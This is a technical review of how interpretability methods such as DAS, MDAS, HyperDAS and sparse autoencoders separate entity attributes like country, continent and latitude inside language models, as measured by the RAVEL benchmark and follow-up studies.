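For cities, Huang and colleagues also measured how often swapping the feature for one attribute changes each of the other attributes. With DAS, swapping the continent feature also changed the timezone 62% of the time. The wording of the answers may explain some of this, because most timezones start with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai".

MDAS greatly reduced such side effects, but still had difficulty separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods (RLAP, DBM, DAS, MDBM and MDAS) had difficulty with these pairs, despite their different training objectives, but language and continent could be separated. The paper concludes that changing one attribute in a difficult pair has "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects" on the other.

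The scores don't support so strong a claim for latitude and longitude. With MDAS, the latitude feature had an Iso score of 91.4%. Longitude accounts for a fifth of that score, so at least 57% of the longitude answers stayed correct. The larger problem is that the swap produced the right latitude in only 47.6% of tests. For country, Iso was 82.7%, so the swap could have changed most of the language answers.

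How well the attributes separate also depends on the layer. In early layers, the country features that MDAS found did not work on unseen cities. Cause was fairly high from layer 8, and Iso rose from about 50% at layer 8 to about 80% at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Huang and colleagues infer that the model gradually separates the attributes as it processes the name, though their curve covers one attribute of one entity type.

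Iso could also rise because later tokens have already copied what they need from the city's name, so a swap at the name has less effect on any answer. Chaudhary and Geiger use this to explain why DAS gets worse after layer 7 in GPT-2 small. But copying should also lower Cause, and the average of the two scores kept improving up to layer 16, so copying is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

### Is the entanglement in the model or in the method?

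A failure to separate two attributes may be due to the model, the method, or a test that requires something incoherent.

The worry about incoherence comes from attributes that entail each other. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), following earlier work, calls two concepts causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. Country and continent are not separable in this sense as facts about the world, since moving Paris to Japan would also move it to Asia. RAVEL assumes that a model can still represent them separately, and the causal model in *MIB* makes this assumption explicit by treating a city's country, continent and language as three separate variables. If a language model computed the continent from the country, intervening on a correct country feature would change both, and RAVEL would count the change in continent as an error.

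This is a fair objection to the test, but it does not explain why the difficult pairs were difficult. Any latitude can go with any longitude, and a city's country does not logically determine its language. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French, which is strange but not contradictory. Changing the continent without changing the country is contradictory, yet MDAS did it fairly well. Its Cause score for continent was 69.2%, and its Iso score of 92.1% means that at least 60% of the country answers stayed correct.

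Chaudhary and Geiger found even better separation in GPT-2 small, where DAS scored about 95% on country and continent in the first seven layers. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they trained and tested DAS on the same 40 cities. The country feature also took up about three quarters of the coordinates at layer 1, which gave DAS a lot of freedom to fit those particular cities.

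Entailment may still have some effect. For every method except PCA, the country feature had more side effects than the continent feature, as expected if changing the country tends to change the continent too. With DAS, the Iso scores were 30.1% for country and 67.3% for continent. MDAS, which penalizes side effects during training, removed most of them and raised the scores to 82.7% and 92.1%.

There is some evidence that models link these facts. *More than Correlation* (2023) edited GPT-Neo's hidden states for Tokyo until a linear probe decoded them as the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The model's predictions then shifted from Asian countries to South American ones. If a model uses a city's location to work out its country, no method should be able to change the location alone. However, the edit followed the probe's gradient and could also have altered information about the country. In Llama2-7B,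 the MDAS longitude feature had an Iso score of 93.1%, so most country answers stayed the same after that swap.

For Llama3-8B, a newer model, Sun and colleagues trained a network to choose both the tokens and the subspace from a description of the attribute. The network learned highly similar subspaces for latitude and longitude, which suggests that their overlap is not peculiar to Llama2-7B or to the last token. But the subspaces for all city attributes were fairly similar, and the network may have made similar choices partly because the descriptions were similar. Conversely, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that steering a model with features in separate spaces can still affect several concepts.

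The five supervised methods share the same restrictions, so their agreement is less informative than it first appears. Each works on one token at one layer and swaps a linear part of the hidden vector. If a model spreads latitude over several tokens or encodes it nonlinearly, all five would fail. Sun and colleagues point out that for some entities, the last token of the name does not hold the relevant information, and that their own method also works only if the features are linear. Nonlinear methods could search more widely, but Muratore and Mathis avoid them because a successful result would be weaker evidence about the model.

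A successful separation is therefore more informative than a failed one. If swapping a language feature leaves the continent unchanged on held-out cities, then some subspace separates the two. The failures on latitude and longitude show only that five related searches found no clean separation at one place in the model. Shared storage is a plausible explanation, but the ripple effects may still be avoidable.

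Huang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and encourage others to intervene at different tokens and layers. They also warn that other methods might work better on models with different architectures or training, and recommend repeating the comparison on each new model before choosing a method.

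## What later tests found and what a high score shows

Huang and colleagues tested one kind of SAE, which they trained on sentences about each entity type. Its low score might have come from that training and might not hold for SAEs in general. Later researchers ran parts of RAVEL on supervised methods less constrained than MDAS and on larger SAEs trained on general text.

### Public sparse autoencoders

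Chaudhary and Geiger tested four public SAEs for GPT-2 small: one from OpenAI, one by Joseph Bloom and two from Apollo Research. Apollo trained both of its SAEs to preserve the model's final output, and trained one ("e2e+ds") to preserve the hidden vectors of later layers too. Chaudhary and Geiger deliberately made the test easy by using only cities with one-token names and by starting each prompt that checked the model's knowledge with five solved examples. For every method, they learned a mask to select which coordinates to swap, as in DBM.

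These are the results at layer 1, in percent:

| Coordinates | Country: Cause | Country: Iso | Continent: Cause | Continent: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 99 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 49 | 97 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 48 | 97 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e+ds) | 86 | 33 | 32 | 82 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e) | 84 | 24 | 24 | 81 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 37 | 52 |

DAS has a Disentangle score of about 95%, the neurons and the OpenAI SAE score a little over 70%, and the other three score between 43% and 59%.

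The 70% is probably less impressive than it looks. The mask swapped 89% of the neurons to change the country, but only 12% to change the continent. If slightly under half of the city pairs shared a continent, which is plausible for 40 cities that a small model knows, swapping the whole vector would give a country Cause score near 100% and an Iso score just under 50%. Swapping nothing would also give a continent Cause score just under 50% and an Iso score near 100%. The neurons and the OpenAI SAE both had scores very close to these, so neither may have separated the two attributes at all.

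Some of the SAEs also damaged the vector before any swap. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 vector with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction, GPT-2 small kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities, compared with 95% for the OpenAI SAE.

*MIB* compared methods on the newer models Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, using the continent, country and language of cities. Half of its base prompts ask about the target attribute and half ask about another one, so the single accuracy it reports is close to a Disentangle score. *MIB* trains DAS on both kinds of prompt, which makes this version more like MDAS than the original DAS. The SAEs come from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer, in percent.

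| Method | Gemma-2: continent | country | language | Llama-3.1: continent | country | language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Masked neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Masked SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Full vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

SAE features score one point higher than neurons in two columns and two to nine points lower in the other four. For country, SAE features do about as well as copying the whole vector. DAS scores highest in every column, though its lead over neurons for country on Gemma-2 is only two points. Picking the best layer raises the scores of all the methods somewhat. DAS scores six to ten points lower when averaged over layers.

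Huang and colleagues used a classifier to choose SAE entries, but both later studies used masks that selected entries by their effect. The SAEs still did no better than neurons overall, so a poor choice of entries is unlikely to be the main reason for the SAEs' low scores.

### Using RAVEL to rank SAEs

*SAEBench* uses RAVEL as one of eight tests to rank SAEs against each other. Its version runs on Gemma-2-2B and covers three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). It keeps the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model is most accurate. For each SAE, it trains a multi-task mask on 7,000 examples, half for Cause and half for Iso, and computes the score on a separate 3,000.

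A typical Gemma Scope SAE scores about 0.70 on the *SAEBench* version, while MDAS scored 60.1% on the original Entity test, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. *SAEBench* leaves out several of the attributes that were hardest for the original methods, including latitude, longitude, birth year and the past tense of verbs. It also uses a newer model and trains the mask using the wanted answers. A much better comparison for the SAE's 0.70 is the 0.87 that a combination of MDAS and masking scored on the same data.

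Scores generally rise with the number of active entries. The best SAEs on this test have more than 400 active entries per token, although researchers usually aim for 20 to 200. *SAEBench* suggests that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each active entry.

Within the usual range, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, perform best at the largest size tested (about 65,000 entries). They also do best on a test for "feature absorption", which may partly explain this result. An example of absorption is an SAE that learns one entry for India and another for "Asia except India". Because India already implies Asia, the SAE can use one fewer active entry for an Indian city. But swapping the Asia entry would then leave the city's continent unchanged, and swapping the India entry would change its country and continent together.

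Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how far researchers can trust these rankings. He ran the test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 |
| Iso | 0.736 | 0.018 |
| Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 |

If the errors in Cause and Iso were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The actual figure is less than a tenth of that, so runs with a higher Cause score must have had an Iso score lower by almost the same amount. The mask seems to balance the two differently on each run. Chanin estimates that a difference between two SAEs is reliable at 0.004 for Disentangle, but only at 0.075 for Cause. Cause and Iso are still worth reading separately, but only if each is averaged over several runs.

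Chanin also deliberately broke an SAE by shuffling its decoder directions, so that each entry wrote the wrong direction back into the hidden vector. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, below the 0.5 for doing nothing, presumably because the altered vector changed answers that should have stayed the same. Two tests based on classifiers and one based on written descriptions of the entries gave the broken SAE nearly the same scores as the intact one, because they never use the decoder.

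*From Isolation to Entanglement* also gives a reason to test interventions directly. It varies how strongly concepts such as sentiment, domain and tense are correlated in the data. SAE features tended to correspond to at most one concept, but steering the model with a feature generally affected several.

Chanin could not check whether a better RAVEL score means that an SAE has found truer features. For other tests, he trained SAEs on synthetic vectors built from known features and compared each SAE's score with how well it had recovered those features. He could not do this for RAVEL because it needs a real language model that answers questions, and nobody has a list of such a model's true features.

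### Supervised methods with more freedom

With MDAS, a researcher has to choose which token to intervene on. Sun and colleagues developed HyperDAS, which selects both the token and the subspace automatically, though the researcher still chooses the layer.

1. A second network reads a description such as "the country of a city", together with the hidden vectors that the language model produces on the base and source prompts.
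2. It scores each pairing of a base token with a source token and selects the pairs to use.
3. It produces a vector $\mathbf{v}$, which determines the subspace for the swap.
4. The language model runs on the base prompt with that part of the selected vectors swapped.

The third step starts from a learned matrix $W_0$, whose 128 rows are orthonormal directions, and reflects it:

$$W = W_0\left(I - 2\,\frac{\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top}{\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{v}}\right)$$

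The reflection flips the component along $\mathbf{v}$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged, so the subspaces for any two attributes share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. The method can therefore separate country from continent only through the remaining two dimensions or the choice of tokens.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama3-8B. In the table, the Cause and Iso columns are plain averages over the five entity types.

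| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 64.4 | 87.4 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one network per entity type | 72.5 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric, one network per entity type | 64.1 | 89.8 | 76.9 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric, one network for all types | 12.0 | 97.6 | 54.8 |

These numbers can be compared with each other but not with those for Llama2-7B. MDAS, for example, has a Cause score of 74.3% for verbs here, but 8.8% in the original Entity test.

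Most of the 8.7-point gain over MDAS comes from cities and verbs. For Nobel laureates, the two methods are practically tied.

If a method has located a concept, it should read the concept from the source prompt and write it into the base prompt at the same kind of place. The symmetric version of HyperDAS requires this, which removes nearly all of the average gain. It still does much better than MDAS on cities, but it does worse on verbs. When one symmetric network has to handle all five entity types, it almost stops changing the target attribute and scores 54.8%, close to the score for making no change at all.

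For cities with three-token names, the ordinary version nearly always reads from the last token of the source name but tends to write to the second-last token of the base name. That is an odd place for the model to store the city's country, because it has not yet processed the whole name. The swap may work because later tokens draw on whatever information is at that position.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition based on *MIB*. One team entered two variants of DAS that change how it learns its subspace. The first adds a small neural network to the training step that mixes the base and source features, and the second adds only a tanh function, which squeezes each number to between −1 and 1.

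On Llama-3.1, both variants scored higher at their best layers than ordinary DAS. Continent rose from 83% to 89% and language from 70% to 79%. Country improved the most, from 64% to 78% with one variant and 79% with the other. The larger addition did no better than the tanh function alone, which suggests that the gain did not come simply from added flexibility.

### Finding the answer or inserting it

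The more freedom a method has, the more ways it has to score well without describing the model correctly. Sun and colleagues discuss this risk at length. If the network in HyperDAS had access to the attribute the base prompt is about, it could swap the entire vector when that attribute is the target and do nothing otherwise. Cause and Iso would both be high, although the method would have found no feature for any attribute. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hide the attribute in the base prompt from the network.

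They also restrict how the network can combine tokens. At test time, each base token can match only one source token, and vice versa. During training, the network can blend several tokens, but an added loss pushes it toward one-to-one matches.

Sun and colleagues trained three versions with different strengths of this loss. The version trained without it copied the last token of the source name into most of the base prompt. The version with too strong a loss mixed all the hidden vectors together and failed completely under one-to-one matching. Yet all three versions had Disentangle scores of about 94% when they could blend tokens.

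More generally, a flexible nonlinear featurizer could make an intervention succeed even if the hidden vector has no separate value for the attribute. Suppose the vector only identifies the city, and later layers look up each fact separately. The featurizer could learn its own table of cities and continents and use it to rewrite the Paris vector as "Europe" plus a remainder. After "Europe" is swapped for "Asia", the featurizer's inverse could produce a vector that makes the model answer "Asia" when asked for the continent and "France" when asked for the country, as long as such a vector exists.

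Sutter and colleagues formalized this argument in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), proving that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted featurizer can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their featurizers achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task.

Arad and colleagues cite this work and call for more checks on the shared-task results. The objection may apply less to the variant with the small neural network, because that network is used only during training. If the final featurizer is just the learned rotation, its swaps are linear.

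The usual reply to Sutter and colleagues is to keep the featurizer linear, which rules out an arbitrary lookup table. But a linear featurizer is still very flexible. A set of 128 directions in a 4,096-entry vector has more than 500,000 adjustable numbers, and DAS found working subspaces in very wide networks with random weights.

A linear swap can also succeed for the wrong reason, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* In a made-up example, the first of two neurons is −1 for European cities and 1 for Asian ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every city, but later layers would answer "Asia" if it became positive. Let the base vector be $(-1,0)$ and the source vector $(1,0)$, and swap along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

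$$\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second neuron is now 1, and the model outputs "Asia". The first neuron supplied the information and the second produced the answer, but the model never connects them in ordinary use. Although the swapped-in value came from a real run, no city produces the resulting vector.

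In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues showed that the definition of an illusion Makelov and colleagues used can also cover explanations that seem correct and desirable, so it would reject good explanations too. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the subspaces. This is a serious objection to the proposed test for illusions, but by the arithmetic above, a swap can still succeed even if the model doesn't normally use the swapped direction.

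Testing on new entities protects against a memorized table, but it would not reveal the false continent feature in the example, because the first neuron also separates new European cities from new Asian ones and the swap would keep working. Iso would not reveal it either if the second neuron affected only answers about continents. One-to-one matching would make no difference, because the swap already uses one token from each prompt.

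A high score on new entities is good evidence that a researcher can control the attribute at that point in the model with few side effects on the other attributes tested. Showing that the model itself uses the feature requires further evidence, for example that the swapped vectors resemble ones the model produces on ordinary prompts, and that removing the feature leaves the model unable to answer.

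*SAEBench* notes that RAVEL can give a good score to a feature that is only part of the representation, because changing a few SAE entries can be enough to change the answer even when many others carry the same concept. It therefore added two tests that set the chosen entries to zero and measure what classifiers can still detect. In Chanin's audit, these were the least reliable tests. One ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, and the other gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained.
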